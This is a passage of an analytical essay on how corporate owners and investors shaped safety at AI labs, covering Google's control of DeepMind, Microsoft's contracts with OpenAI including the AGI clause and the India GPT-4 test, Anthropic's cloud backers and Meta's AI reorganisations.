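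Subsidiaries often have such letters, and this one isn't suspicious. But a company with one customer and no employees of its own can't resist its owner for long.

The accounts also show a profit of £174m for 2024. Income exceeded administrative expenses by 19% that year and by 10% in 2023, but these margins depended largely on how Alphabet priced the research that DeepMind sold to other companies in the group. The profit therefore does not show that DeepMind's inventions were covering their costs. The accounts also cover only one British company, not everyone who works on Gemini.

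DeepMind's researchers did have one source of power, the ability to leave, and many used it in 2026. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, reported that in one week in June Google lost Noam Shazeer, a co-leader of Gemini, to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel prize for work at DeepMind, to Anthropic. Employees attributed the departures to rivals' offers, the hope of getting rich from shares in labs about to go public, and frustration at being behind, though Turner left for an ethical reason.

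If researchers like Turner leave embedded labs for standalone ones, the selection effect that began with Anthropic's founders will continue with each resignation.

### The merger of 2023 and the moves of 2024

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Nolan recalls, Google declared a "code red" because it feared for its search business. In April 2023 Pichai merged DeepMind with Google Brain, Google's AI research group in California, to form Google DeepMind. Fortune (2023) called the merger Google's latest move to avoid falling behind in the AI race.

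In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis (2023) told staff that building capable AI "safely and responsibly" required greater speed, stronger collaboration and simpler decisions. He also promised to work closely with Google's product groups. In 2014, freedom from product work had been one of the attractions of the sale to Google.

Hassabis also gained from the merger, because he had failed to take DeepMind out of Google but now ran most of Google's AI research. Google got a lab that would work on its products, and Hassabis, who cared about safety, got authority over a much larger group of researchers. The merger also left one fewer team in the race, which usually lowers the danger in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. Anyone who sees the merger only as a loss for safety has to assume these effects were small.

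The 2023 merger only partly integrated the two labs, and sources differ on what it changed. DeepMind's directors wrote in the 2024 accounts that it "had no impact on the operations of the company", though they meant the British legal entity. Huxiu reports that the lab's freedom to do pure research shrank considerably, and that Hassabis said it was now wartime and compared OpenAI and Microsoft to an enemy who had parked tanks on the lawn. The Straits Times reports that researchers from the two former labs kept working on separate continents, which complicated decisions and frustrated people in both places.

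The lab's official mission changed as well. In its accounts for 2022, DeepMind gave the mission as "to solve intelligence to advance science and benefit humanity". Two years later it was to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity and improve billions of people's lives". Dropping science and adding "billions of people's lives" sounds like a product company, but the word "responsibly" was also new. Mission statements are easy to write, and this one could support either view.

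In April 2024 Pichai announced in a note to employees, *Building for our AI future*, that the Responsible AI teams in Google's research division would join Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Google had recently moved other responsibility teams into its central Trust and Safety department. He wrote that the aim was clearer accountability and a stronger "feedback loop between models, products, and users". He also announced standard launch requirements for AI features and more spending on red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave.

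The teams that moved to Trust and Safety probably included RESIN, a group of about 30 people that reviewed projects for ethical problems. *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* reports that 90% of RESIN's staff moved there after its founder left her post. Trust and Safety was already part of Google's global affairs division, which would receive DeepMind's responsibility team in 2026.

Later in 2024 Google moved the Gemini app team into DeepMind, The Decoder reported in *Google restructures AI efforts, moves Gemini back to DeepMind*. Hassabis then oversaw research, a mass-market product and a large part of the responsibility staff. These years were not simply a retreat from safety, since Google had placed more safety staff close to the people building its models, though this also placed them close to a product that needed users.

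### A new head in August 2026

Google's Gemini model briefly led the field in November 2025, before Anthropic and OpenAI overtook it. Reuters' *Inside The Google Executive Moves That Led To its Big AI Reshuffle* (2026) reports that Google co-founder Sergey Brin told hundreds of employees in April 2026 that the lab must move faster, just after Anthropic previewed its Claude Mythos model. Outsiders rarely get more direct evidence of deployment pressure, but Reuters relied on an anonymous source, and Brin may have wanted faster research as much as earlier launches.

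On 5 August Kavukcuoglu took over from Hassabis, who stayed on as chair and adviser. Kavukcuoglu had been at DeepMind for 13 years, but he became a senior vice president rather than chief executive, as Hassabis had been. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that Google was partly absorbing the lab into the rest of the company. One called the change a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". A Google spokesperson disputed that power was moving to California and said that the lab would keep its own leadership and research autonomy.

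Outsiders mostly attributed the change to competition. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) quotes Dan Shipper, who runs an AI subscription service, as saying that Google had to catch up on coding, while Hassabis cared more about other research directions even if they mattered less in the current competition. The Straits Times also linked the change to Google losing ground to competitors, and noted that the company's huge spending put pressure on Kavukcuoglu to show results quickly.

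The messages Pichai and Hassabis sent to staff fit this explanation. Pichai wrote that the company had to "accelerate all this work". Neither message contains the word "safety", though Hassabis wrote about making sure that AGI goes well for humanity and said his new role would give him time for it. Announcements of new jobs seldom discuss testing, so the absence of the word is only weak evidence.

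Hassabis's change of job matters more. He may well do more for safety as an adviser with time to talk to governments than he did as a manager with a product to ship, but an adviser can't hold back a model. If tests of a Gemini model gave worrying results the week before launch, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai would now be responsible, and they also have a product to sell. Before August, a founder who had spent years trying to limit Google's control stood between the lab and Pichai. No public record shows Hassabis using that position to stop a launch, so it is difficult to know how much protection the change removed.

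### The responsibility team moves to global affairs

Later that month, staff learned that about 90 people would move from the lab to Google's global affairs division, which handles lobbying and public policy. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dated the transfer to early September. The Wall Street Journal first reported the move after seeing an internal email and message-board discussions, and Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* summarises its report.

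The team tests whether Google's models could help someone cause nuclear, biological or chemical harm. It also studies how people interact with chatbots, including the psychological effects. The weapons tests are among the most important for a frontier lab to do well, because a failure could hurt people who have never used the product.

Members of the team objected that the move would make their research less independent and reduce their ability to detect threats. They expected to see less of what the Gemini developers were doing, which would make it harder to work out which questions to ask. Some asked to join research teams that were staying in DeepMind, and Google refused. Google replied that many of its teams work on safety and that "bringing our AI responsibility teams closer together" would strengthen their influence on its models and products.

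Google's reply is fairly plausible, because Trust and Safety was already in global affairs and the transfer does bring responsibility teams together. But it also moves responsibility staff away from the people who build models, when Pichai's reasoning in 2024 was that the two groups should be close. Google may have had good reasons to change its mind, but it hasn't explained publicly what was wrong with the earlier arrangement.

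Holmstrom and Milgrom's case for dividing up work is an economic argument for the transfer, though Google didn't make it. Kavukcuoglu has every reason to care about launches and users. Moving testers out of the lab might make them more independent, because testers who report to someone else have less to fear from him if they find a problem.

But the choice of department removes much of this advantage. Global affairs manages Google's relations with governments, and a finding that a Gemini model helps with biological weapons could bring regulation. Its managers might be tempted to soften or delay such a report, though they might also push harder than product managers would for a fix before any official finds out. If Google's main aim had been independence, an audit department or a board committee would have been a better choice.

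Access to the models is probably more important than the reporting line. A tester who gets a finished model a week before release can check for known dangers, but one who follows its training can notice strange behaviour early and design a new test for it. Google could have answered the objection by publishing what access the team would keep. Until it does, the staff's fear remains a prediction. They know the work well, but they would also have preferred to stay where they were, as most employees do in a reorganisation.

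### Did Google make the lab less safe?

DeepMind had the same owner throughout this period, so ownership alone can't explain why its conduct changed so much. Google's position in the AI race did change. Google left DeepMind fairly free while it thought it was ahead, and made both big reorganisations when it was behind, merging DeepMind with Google Brain when ChatGPT appeared and replacing DeepMind's head when Anthropic and OpenAI had pulled ahead again.

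This pattern fits both the racing models from the previous section and the idea that a parent company reacts strongly when a rival threatens its core business, as ChatGPT threatened Google's search. The two explanations are compatible, and DeepMind's history alone isn't enough to tell them apart. Hassabis has blamed competition. Huxiu reports that he had hoped to weigh each step more carefully and that the fierce commercial rivalry was not what he had originally planned.

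Google's behaviour before ChatGPT is further evidence that product companies don't always rush. Google researchers invented the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, and published it in 2017. Google was then slow to release a chatbot based on it, and some Alphabet leaders came to regret the delay. Arrow's argument predicts both this delay and the hurry that followed ChatGPT. Google may have delayed because it feared harming users, its search business, or both.

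The hurry led to public mistakes. An advertisement for Google's chatbot contained a false statement, and the company's image generator drew Nazi soldiers as Black people. In 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its model card. These were failures of checking under pressure, which critics of embedded labs would expect. But none was close to catastrophic, and standalone labs have also had embarrassing launches.

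But Google also paid for years of research that brought in no revenue from outside the group. That research produced AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, which DeepMind gave to scientists free of charge. Few investors would have been so patient with a lab whose best-known achievement for some time was winning at the board game Go. A lab that doesn't need income has little reason to launch anything early, so a rich parent company can remove deployment pressure as well as create it. Google seems mostly to have removed it during DeepMind's first nine years there.

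Google's willingness to wait for profits was not the same as caution about harm, however, and it could stop waiting whenever the research became valuable. This seems to be roughly what happened. DeepMind had the most freedom while its work mattered little to Google's profits, and that protection weakened as its models became powerful enough for safety to matter more.

Hassabis reportedly resisted some commercial projects, which shows that the head of an embedded lab can say no. From 2015, DeepMind discussed an AI trading venture with the asset manager BlackRock, then pursued it alone with more than 20 researchers and engineers. The system sometimes beat the market in simulations, but Hassabis did not make it a priority and the project faded. The episode concerned money and attention and had little to do with safety.

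Another refusal counts against the assumption that DeepMind would have been safer if it were independent of Google's profit motive. Around 2019, according to four people familiar with the episode, OpenAI proposed to Hassabis that if either lab came close to AGI, it would tell the other and the two would then work together. They said OpenAI wanted to make sure that neither lab cut corners on safety. Hassabis preferred to go ahead alone, and no one has reported that Google made him refuse.

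DeepMind's record was also mixed when it was most independent. A research lab with high ideals can convince itself that a good purpose excuses a shortcut. DeepMind, not Google's advertising business, obtained patient records from London's Royal Free hospital under a deal that Britain's data regulator later found had broken the law.

Being part of Google has also helped some of DeepMind's ethical research reach products. In 2021, Iason Gabriel's team warned about bias, misinformation and people's trust in machines that seem human. According to Huxiu, his later work on flattery influenced how Google trains Gemini. That work treats a chatbot's praise as a way of exploiting users' wish for approval. A university philosopher with the same idea would have found it harder to get it into a product with hundreds of millions of users.

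#### The delay of Gemini 3.5 Pro

Google announced Gemini 3.5 Pro in May 2026 and promised it for June. It missed that date and another in mid-July, and still had not released the model in August, by which time Nolan counted three missed deadlines. Google did not release the model even though Anthropic and OpenAI were taking its customers, which shows that a product company under pressure does not always ship whatever it has.

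The delay is poor evidence of caution, though. Three DeepMind engineers blamed it on Google's failure to prioritize coding, and one said the company had been preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. A Google spokesperson said the model was in testing, which could refer to safety tests, quality tests or both. If the engineers are right, Google waited because the product wasn't good enough to sell. Commercial pressure can delay or hurry a launch, but only hurrying it has an obvious bearing on safety.

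The engineers' explanation suggests that the parent's revenue model affected what the lab worked on. Google, which had a search engine to defend, concentrated on chat, while Anthropic, which had none, concentrated on coding. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, added that Google could do well even without the best model because it also has chips, a cloud and popular products. He thought winning on models was close to a matter of survival for Anthropic and OpenAI. If he is right, Google can fall behind for a while without putting itself at risk and the other two can't, which should make Google the most patient of the three. But Brin's speech and the 60-hour weeks that one engineer described suggest that people inside the lab didn't feel they could be patient.

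#### What one lab's history can show

DeepMind's history shows that a lab's founders can win safety conditions from a buyer and still be unable to enforce them. It also shows that a parent company may refuse to let a lab go because the company's other products depend on the lab's work. A single well-documented case is enough to establish that these mechanisms of control exist.

DeepMind's history can't show how much Google's ownership affected safety, because nobody knows what DeepMind would have done if Google hadn't bought it. The lab might have run out of money by 2016, spent a decade publishing careful research and turning down commercial work, or raised billions from another technology company and released a chatbot before OpenAI did. Each is a reasonable guess, and each implies a different answer to whether Google's ownership made safety worse.

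Comparing DeepMind with its own past is of limited help. Hardly any public measurements of its safety work go back to 2014, when its systems played Atari games and there was little to test. If DeepMind did more testing in 2026 than in 2016, the increase would mainly reflect more dangerous models. A useful measure would have to compare the amount of testing with the danger the models posed, and outsiders can't do this for most of the period.

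The months after September 2026 could be more informative, because outsiders can now use Google's model cards to check whether the tests for biological and chemical dangers become shorter and whether the cards appear later. But Google changed the lab's head, concentrated its leadership in California and moved the responsibility team within about a month of each other, all while it was behind its rivals. If testing got worse, any of these could be the cause. Comparing Google with Anthropic and OpenAI over the same months would at least help separate changes at Google from changes across the industry.

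## OpenAI and Microsoft from 2019 to 2026

From 2019, Microsoft supplied OpenAI with money and computers while a nonprofit board stayed in charge, roughly the arrangement that DeepMind's founders had failed to get from Google. Microsoft never owned OpenAI or had a vote on its board, but it gained a great deal of influence. When the board fired OpenAI's chief executive in 2023, Microsoft was ready within two days to hire him and anyone who wanted to follow.

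Most of what outsiders know about the relationship comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it about $38m. He accused its leaders of turning a charity into a business and Microsoft of helping them. The case made private messages and sworn testimony public, but GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 of the documents, notes that they are a partial record chosen to support Musk's claims. The trial did not settle whether Microsoft had done anything wrong, because the jury found in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

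### What Microsoft got for its money

In 2019 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told its chief executive, Satya Nadella, that he "got very, very worried" when he compared Microsoft's ability to train models with Google's. OpenAI needed computing power. Greg Brockman, one of its founders, wrote in the announcement by OpenAI (2019) that building a product was the obvious way to cover costs, "but that would mean changing our focus". OpenAI would instead license some of its technology to Microsoft. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any particular technology.

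Microsoft invested $1bn in 2019, $2bn in 2021 and $10bn in 2023, and its rights to sell OpenAI's models grew each time. The judge in Musk's case described these contracts in the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), on FindLaw. The table combines her account with announcements from OpenAI (2023), OpenAI (2025) and OpenAI (2026). Azure is Microsoft's cloud computing service, and an API is a service that lets other companies' software use a model.

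| | July 2019 | January 2023 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $1bn, with a claim on profits of up to $20bn | $10bn more, with a claim on up to $60bn, rising 20% a year from 2025 | A stake of about 27%, with no cap on returns | Microsoft remains a major shareholder |
| Computing power | Microsoft is the only cloud provider | Microsoft is still the only provider | OpenAI can buy elsewhere but commits to another $250bn of Azure services | Microsoft is the "primary" provider |
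| Licence to the models | Exclusive right to sell one model for a year; AGI excluded | Wider rights; AGI still excluded | Rights until 2032, including models built after AGI | Rights until 2032, no longer exclusive |
| Share of revenue | None announced | None announced; later reports give 20% in each direction | OpenAI pays until a panel verifies AGI | OpenAI pays until 2030, up to a cap; Microsoft pays nothing |
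| Sales | Microsoft is the "preferred partner" | Both companies sell the models, but only on Azure | OpenAI's API stays on Azure until AGI; other products can run anywhere | OpenAI can sell everything on any cloud; new products normally reach Azure first |

*OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* reports the 20% that OpenAI pays. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports the 20% that Microsoft used to pay on its own sales of OpenAI models. The companies didn't publish the cap, but GeekWire, citing The Information, puts it at $38bn.

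A lab that can train its models on only one company's machines has to keep that company satisfied. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, testified that large funding made the difference between "an ant and a cat". But Microsoft could not easily end the partnership either. Nadella testified that the company couldn't afford to build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself, so it was "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI". *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) reports that OpenAI accounted for 45% of Microsoft's $625bn backlog of cloud orders at the end of 2025. With about $280bn of orders at stake, Microsoft had reason to hesitate before cutting OpenAI off.

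The licence probably matters more for safety, because it lets a second company decide when to release a model. Microsoft (2023) described that year's deal as allowing each company to "independently commercialize" the technology. If either company can release a model, the public gets it as soon as the less cautious one is ready, so extra months of testing at OpenAI may not protect anyone.

The companies' announcements didn't mention that Microsoft could also veto some of OpenAI's decisions. Under the 2019 partnership agreement, OpenAI needed its investors' approval for "Major Decisions", such as a merger or a change of structure. Investors voted in proportion to the money they had put in, and Microsoft had put in 85% of the total. It used this position in 2025, when OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The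 documents don't show a similar veto over launches or safety tests.

Microsoft could also press OpenAI to sell more. Mira Murati, a senior OpenAI executive, testified that the goal staff heard most often in 2022 was $100m in revenue. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told staff that Nadella and Scott wanted to see this before Microsoft's next investment, which could be as much as $10bn. OpenAI expanded its sales team in response. This is the clearest sworn evidence that Microsoft added to deployment pressure, but it is secondhand and doesn't show that OpenAI cut any test to reach the target, and a venture capital fund might have asked for the same thing.

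Microsoft's interest in those sales went well beyond its share of profits. Amy Hood, its finance chief, wrote in 2019 that if OpenAI succeeded, the main financial return would come from cloud services. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that by early 2023 Microsoft was also planning for a $92bn return on the $13bn it had invested. Microsoft had so much to gain from wider use of the models that it shared many of the incentives of a parent company, although it was not OpenAI's parent.

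### The AGI clause

The AGI clause was supposed to limit those incentives once OpenAI reached AGI. OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when that had happened, and Microsoft would have no rights to the resulting system. CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft* quotes OpenAI's 2023 description of these terms.

The clause made sense as a safeguard because a company with a licence wants to sell what it has licensed. If OpenAI built something too dangerous to sell, the board might want to keep it in the lab, but couldn't if Microsoft already had the right to put it in products such as Word. The clause also reassured people who feared that an investor would end up owning a charity's most important invention.

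The AGI clause was a weak safeguard even before the companies changed it. OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", a definition that two companies with billions at stake could easily dispute. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) cites a report by The Information that, under the 2023 agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100bn.

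Profit is a poor measure of danger, because a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might earn very little, while an office assistant could earn $100bn and be fairly harmless. The test would also have let Microsoft keep its rights until OpenAI's systems could earn enough to pay it in full. That is roughly what an investor would want, and it has little to do with safety. The clause did nothing about models short of AGI, however badly either company handled them.

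By 2025 the clause was causing trouble between the companies. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* notes that OpenAI's board could declare AGI on its own and that OpenAI stood to gain financially from doing so. But OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval for its new structure, and a large funding round depended on finishing the change by the end of the year. Microsoft was therefore in a strong position to renegotiate.

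The October 2025 agreement required an independent expert panel to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. This protected Microsoft against a premature, self-serving declaration. But the published terms gave the panel no power to act if OpenAI stayed silent, so it could not prevent a late declaration, which is more worrying for safety than an early one.

The panel also had less to decide than the old board did. Microsoft would now keep its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, including models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails" that the companies did not describe. AGI still affected Microsoft's exclusivity, its share of revenue and its access to confidential research methods. But by October 2025 the clause was mostly gone as a safeguard, because the board could no longer keep the most powerful models from Microsoft by declaring that AGI had arrived.

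In February 2026 the companies said that the definition of AGI and the process for recognising it were unchanged. In April they agreed that OpenAI's payments would continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison reads as the end of the AGI clause. Microsoft now had a licence with a fixed end date and a capped stream of payments, so neither company needed to know when AGI arrived. OpenAI said the new terms offered simplicity and predictability. The Decoder reported that OpenAI wanted to sell products on Amazon's cloud, and that Microsoft thought this might breach their contract. According to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology*, Amazon had agreed in February to invest up to $50bn in OpenAI.

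Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft gave a safety reason for dropping the agreement intended to keep AGI out of commercial hands. It seems to have ended because of a dispute over cloud sales.

### Bing's chatbot

Microsoft launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine in February 2023, about ten weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Microsoft had little reason to wait, because Bing had only a small share of the search market and a chatbot that answered questions directly threatened far more of Google's income than of Microsoft's. Economists call this Arrow's replacement effect, in which a firm has less incentive to introduce a product that would replace its own existing profits.

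Within days, people with early access reported mistakes and disturbing replies. The chatbot told a New York Times columnist that it loved him. Microsoft replied that the product was a work in progress open only to selected users, according to AllSides' *Microsoft Defends New Bing, Says AI Chatbot Upgrade Is Work in Progress* (2023). GeekWire reported that Microsoft's engineers had found the trouble tended to start in conversations of 15 or more questions, when the model could lose track or copy the user's tone. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, defended the early release, telling Axios, "You can't build the perfect product in a lab," a remark quoted in NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*.

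Microsoft tested the chatbot before releasing it, but the testers evidently missed or underestimated what happened in long chats. In a policy paper for the British government, Microsoft (2023) described red-teaming the underlying model with OpenAI, then running several more rounds on the Bing product, including tests by people who used it normally rather than trying to break it. Microsoft also released the chatbot in stages and limited the length of conversations.

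OpenAI, though not a large product company, had taken the same approach when it released ChatGPT as a "research preview". Two of its board members, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, learned of the release from screenshots on Twitter. McCauley called it "extremely concerning" that a major release could happen that way.

The two companies did differ over when to release GPT-4. Microsoft launched it in the Bing chatbot about five weeks before OpenAI released it under its own name in mid-March. Any changes OpenAI made to the model in those weeks came too late for Bing's first users, which is the problem with a licence that lets both companies launch.

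### A safety board and a test in India

In 2021 the companies set up a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was meant to address this problem by reviewing models before their first release or use in a new product. According to Microsoft's policy paper, they agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review, and their staff prepared documents for the board on each model's risks, including results from adversarial tests. Microsoft then carried out its own review of the finished product. If both companies respected the board, neither could launch before the other was satisfied.

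In 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, first made this public in June 2024 in a New York Times article that the NZ Herald republished. He also said that the board and OpenAI's other safety procedures rarely seemed to slow anything down. Microsoft denied using GPT-4, and Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* treated the claim about the test as the article's only specific complaint and noted that Microsoft disputed it.

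Microsoft later confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 in India. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), which summarises a New Yorker investigation, adds that OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. The users didn't know that they were trying a new model. In its 2023 policy paper, Microsoft had said that the board reviewed GPT-4, but its account of the board didn't mention India. The board may well have reviewed the model after the test.

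Nobody has reported that the test hurt anyone. According to CryptoRank, a former OpenAI employee, Campbell, testified at Musk's trial that the model posed no major risk but that people need to follow safety processes reliably. This seems right. If a company skips a review when the model is fairly safe and a delay would do little harm, it can't expect outsiders to trust it to do the review when the model is dangerous and a rival is about to launch.

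The episode is the best evidence that Microsoft's licence weakened a safety check. Microsoft had the model, so it could run the test whether or not the board agreed. An embedded lab can have the same problem with a product team elsewhere in the company, but a single chief executive can give orders to both.

OpenAI also appears to have handled the incident poorly. Altman didn't mention the test at a board meeting, and McCauley heard about it informally afterward. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, told The New Yorker that the incident had been "kind of completely ignored". Murati said in her deposition that Altman once falsely told her OpenAI's lawyers had decided a new model didn't need to go to the safety board, AI Directory reports. Toner said the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to Lopatto (2026). If Murati is right, someone at OpenAI was also willing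 to avoid the review, so Microsoft's commercial interests can't be the whole explanation.

### Five days in November 2023

The India test was one of the warning signs that led OpenAI's nonprofit board to fire Altman on 17 November 2023, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Publicly, the board said only that he had not been "consistently candid". Murati warned Microsoft 10 to 15 minutes before Altman found out.

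By Saturday evening Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc. (RAI stood for Responsible Artificial Intelligence). On Sunday night Nadella announced that Microsoft would hire Altman and colleagues who joined him. Microsoft estimated the cost at about $25bn, mostly to match the pay and shares that OpenAI had promised its staff. On Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return, with a new board.

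No contract mentioned this power to hire OpenAI's staff, but the power depended on the contracts. The researchers could have gone to many companies, but only Microsoft had the same computers and a licence to the models they had been working on. Nadella boasted that year that "we have the compute, we have the data, we have everything", according to Gulf News' *Microsoft boss 'proud' of profit-making OpenAI investment*. He testified that he had made a similar remark to reassure people that the technology wouldn't disappear if OpenAI collapsed.

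The reversal of Sam Altman's firing in November 2023 mattered for safety because firing the chief executive was the nonprofit board's main way of controlling the lab. The board didn't really have that power if using it would make almost all the employees leave. Microsoft's offer to hire them meant they could leave with little financial risk, when they would otherwise have risked losing valuable shares.

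The board might have lost even without Microsoft's involvement. Brockman and several researchers had quit by Friday night, before Microsoft made any offer, and Scott wrote that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees were promising to resign. The board had also prepared badly. It gave Murati less than a day's notice that she would be running the company, and it never told Nadella clearly what Altman had done. Nadella called this "amateur city", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. A board with a detailed public case and a successor the staff respected would have had a better chance.

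Nadella's explanation was commercial. He said that hiring the staff was "definitely not my preferred thing" but that the worst outcome was for them to join competitors. Nothing in his testimony suggests that he wanted Altman back to weaken safety checks, though his offer had that effect.

Microsoft also had unusual influence over the choice of OpenAI's next board for a company without a vote. Altman asked Nadella, Scott and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, about possible members. Nadella objected to Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. Neither got a seat. Nadella testified that OpenAI had asked for his views and could have ignored them. Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined the board even though Smith thought him "too risky".

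### Microsoft builds its own lab

The crisis showed Microsoft how much it depended on OpenAI. Bill Gates had argued in 2019 that the company should build its own AI, and in March 2024 it took a large step toward doing so by hiring Mustafa Suleyman, one of DeepMind's founders, and most of the staff of his start-up, Inflection, whose models it also licensed. Suleyman became head of a new division, Microsoft AI. Microsoft had made a similar but larger offer to OpenAI's employees four months earlier.

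Microsoft's contract with OpenAI barred it from pursuing AGI on its own before 2030, according to The Decoder. A new agreement lifted the ban in October 2025. By February 2026 Microsoft had its own safety rules for the most capable models, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which covers weapons, hacking, autonomy, loss of human control and harmful manipulation.

Loosening OpenAI's ties to Microsoft may therefore have made AI development more dangerous. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, danger usually increases with the number of competing teams, and the old contract had kept Microsoft, a very rich company, out of the race to AGI. Microsoft's 27% stake in OpenAI tends to reduce the danger, because Microsoft loses less than other rivals do if OpenAI wins.

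### Anthropic's cloud partners

The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, published a staff report on such partnerships in January 2025. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* compared Microsoft's deals with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. The cloud companies received shares, rights to revenue, and varying rights of consultation, control and exclusivity in return for their investment. The labs agreed to spend much of that investment on their investor's cloud. The staff warned that these deals could make it expensive for a lab to change provider and could give the cloud companies sensitive information that their competitors lacked.

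The commission's staff report shows that Microsoft's arrangement with OpenAI was not unique. Anthropic had the same kinds of ties, but to two companies that compete with each other. The staff were studying competition and did not ask whether any investor had pushed a lab to release a model early.

That should make Anthropic harder to pressure. If Amazon threatened to withhold computing power over a delayed launch, Google would have a strong incentive to offer more. OpenAI had no alternative in 2023, when all its work ran on Azure.

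Having two suppliers does not reduce Anthropic's fixed computing bills, however, so it needs sales as much as a lab with one supplier would. Neither investor has a vote, but this is less reassuring than it sounds, because Microsoft had no votes at OpenAI and still held a veto over its structure. Any approval rights in Anthropic's investment contracts therefore matter more than whether the shares carry votes.

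A second cloud provider would not have saved OpenAI's board either, because the board lost when the staff sided with Altman. If Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust used its board majority to remove a popular chief executive, it could face the same kind of revolt, and at least two rich companies would be able to offer the staff jobs.

### OpenAI since the end of exclusivity

OpenAI's commercial behaviour changed quickly once Microsoft relaxed its exclusive rights, and OpenAI's sales and computing are now spread over several clouds. It is too early to tell whether its approach to safety also changed, since Microsoft's exclusive licence ended only in April 2026.

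The end of exclusivity in April 2026 is also less of a dividing line than it looks. OpenAI had agreed to use Google's cloud in the summer of 2025, and it signed a $38bn deal with Amazon six days after the October agreement. Two of the changes that most worry OpenAI's critics also came earlier. OpenAI weakened its pause pledge in 2025 and began testing advertisements in ChatGPT early in 2026, so the end of exclusivity can't have caused either change, though the earlier loosening might have contributed to the advertisements.

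Even if Microsoft was the main source of deployment pressure, there is good reason to doubt that OpenAI will now become more patient. OpenAI has promised at least $388bn to Microsoft and Amazon for cloud services, about nineteen times its 2025 revenue. It now needs enough revenue from customers to pay several suppliers, rather than Microsoft's next investment. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026, which could increase the pressure regardless of what Microsoft wants.

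A better test would be whether the companies still review models together. Neither the October 2025 nor the April 2026 announcement mentions the Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032, so the reason for joint review remains. Amazon was never part of the board, and neither OpenAI nor Amazon has announced a similar body for the models Amazon sells.

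## AI groups inside social media, device, car and rocket companies

Google and Microsoft mostly sell advertising, software and cloud services, which rarely kill anyone when they fail, but some other owners of AI groups make cars and rockets, which can. One might reasonably expect car and rocket makers to be more careful with a chatbot than a social network would be.

An owner's industry could affect safety by influencing how a failure hurts the company and who can force the company to stop. The table compares four owners on both points under US rules. SpaceX has two rows because its rockets and its chatbot, Grok, face very different rules.

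| Product | What a serious failure costs the owner | Who can stop the product in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's chatbots | Lawsuits, fines and bad publicity | Courts, usually after harm |
| Apple's assistant | Customers' trust in an expensive phone | Courts, usually after harm |
| Tesla's driver assistance | Damages for deaths and injuries, and recalls | The road safety agency can order a recall, but Tesla needs no permission to start selling |
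| SpaceX's rockets | A lost rocket and a halt to launches | The aviation agency licenses launches and can keep a rocket on the ground after an accident |
| SpaceX's chatbot | Lawsuits, fines and lost access to some countries | Courts, usually after harm |

### Meta's AI units and its rules for chatbots

Facebook, now Meta, started an AI research group called FAIR in 2013 and hired Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, to run it. FAIR worked rather like a university department. Its researchers published their results and gave away software, including PyTorch, which much of the field uses to train models.

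After ChatGPT appeared, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, set up a separate group in February 2023 to put AI into Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Later that year Meta broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of its members into the new product group. Meta's Llama 4 models disappointed developers in April 2025. Within three months Zuckerberg had agreed to pay $14.3bn for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and had put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new unit called Meta Superintelligence Labs. The unit included FAIR and the product teams. In October Meta cut about 600 of the unit's jobs, some of them at FAIR, but spared the small group building the next frontier model. LeCun announced his departure the following month.

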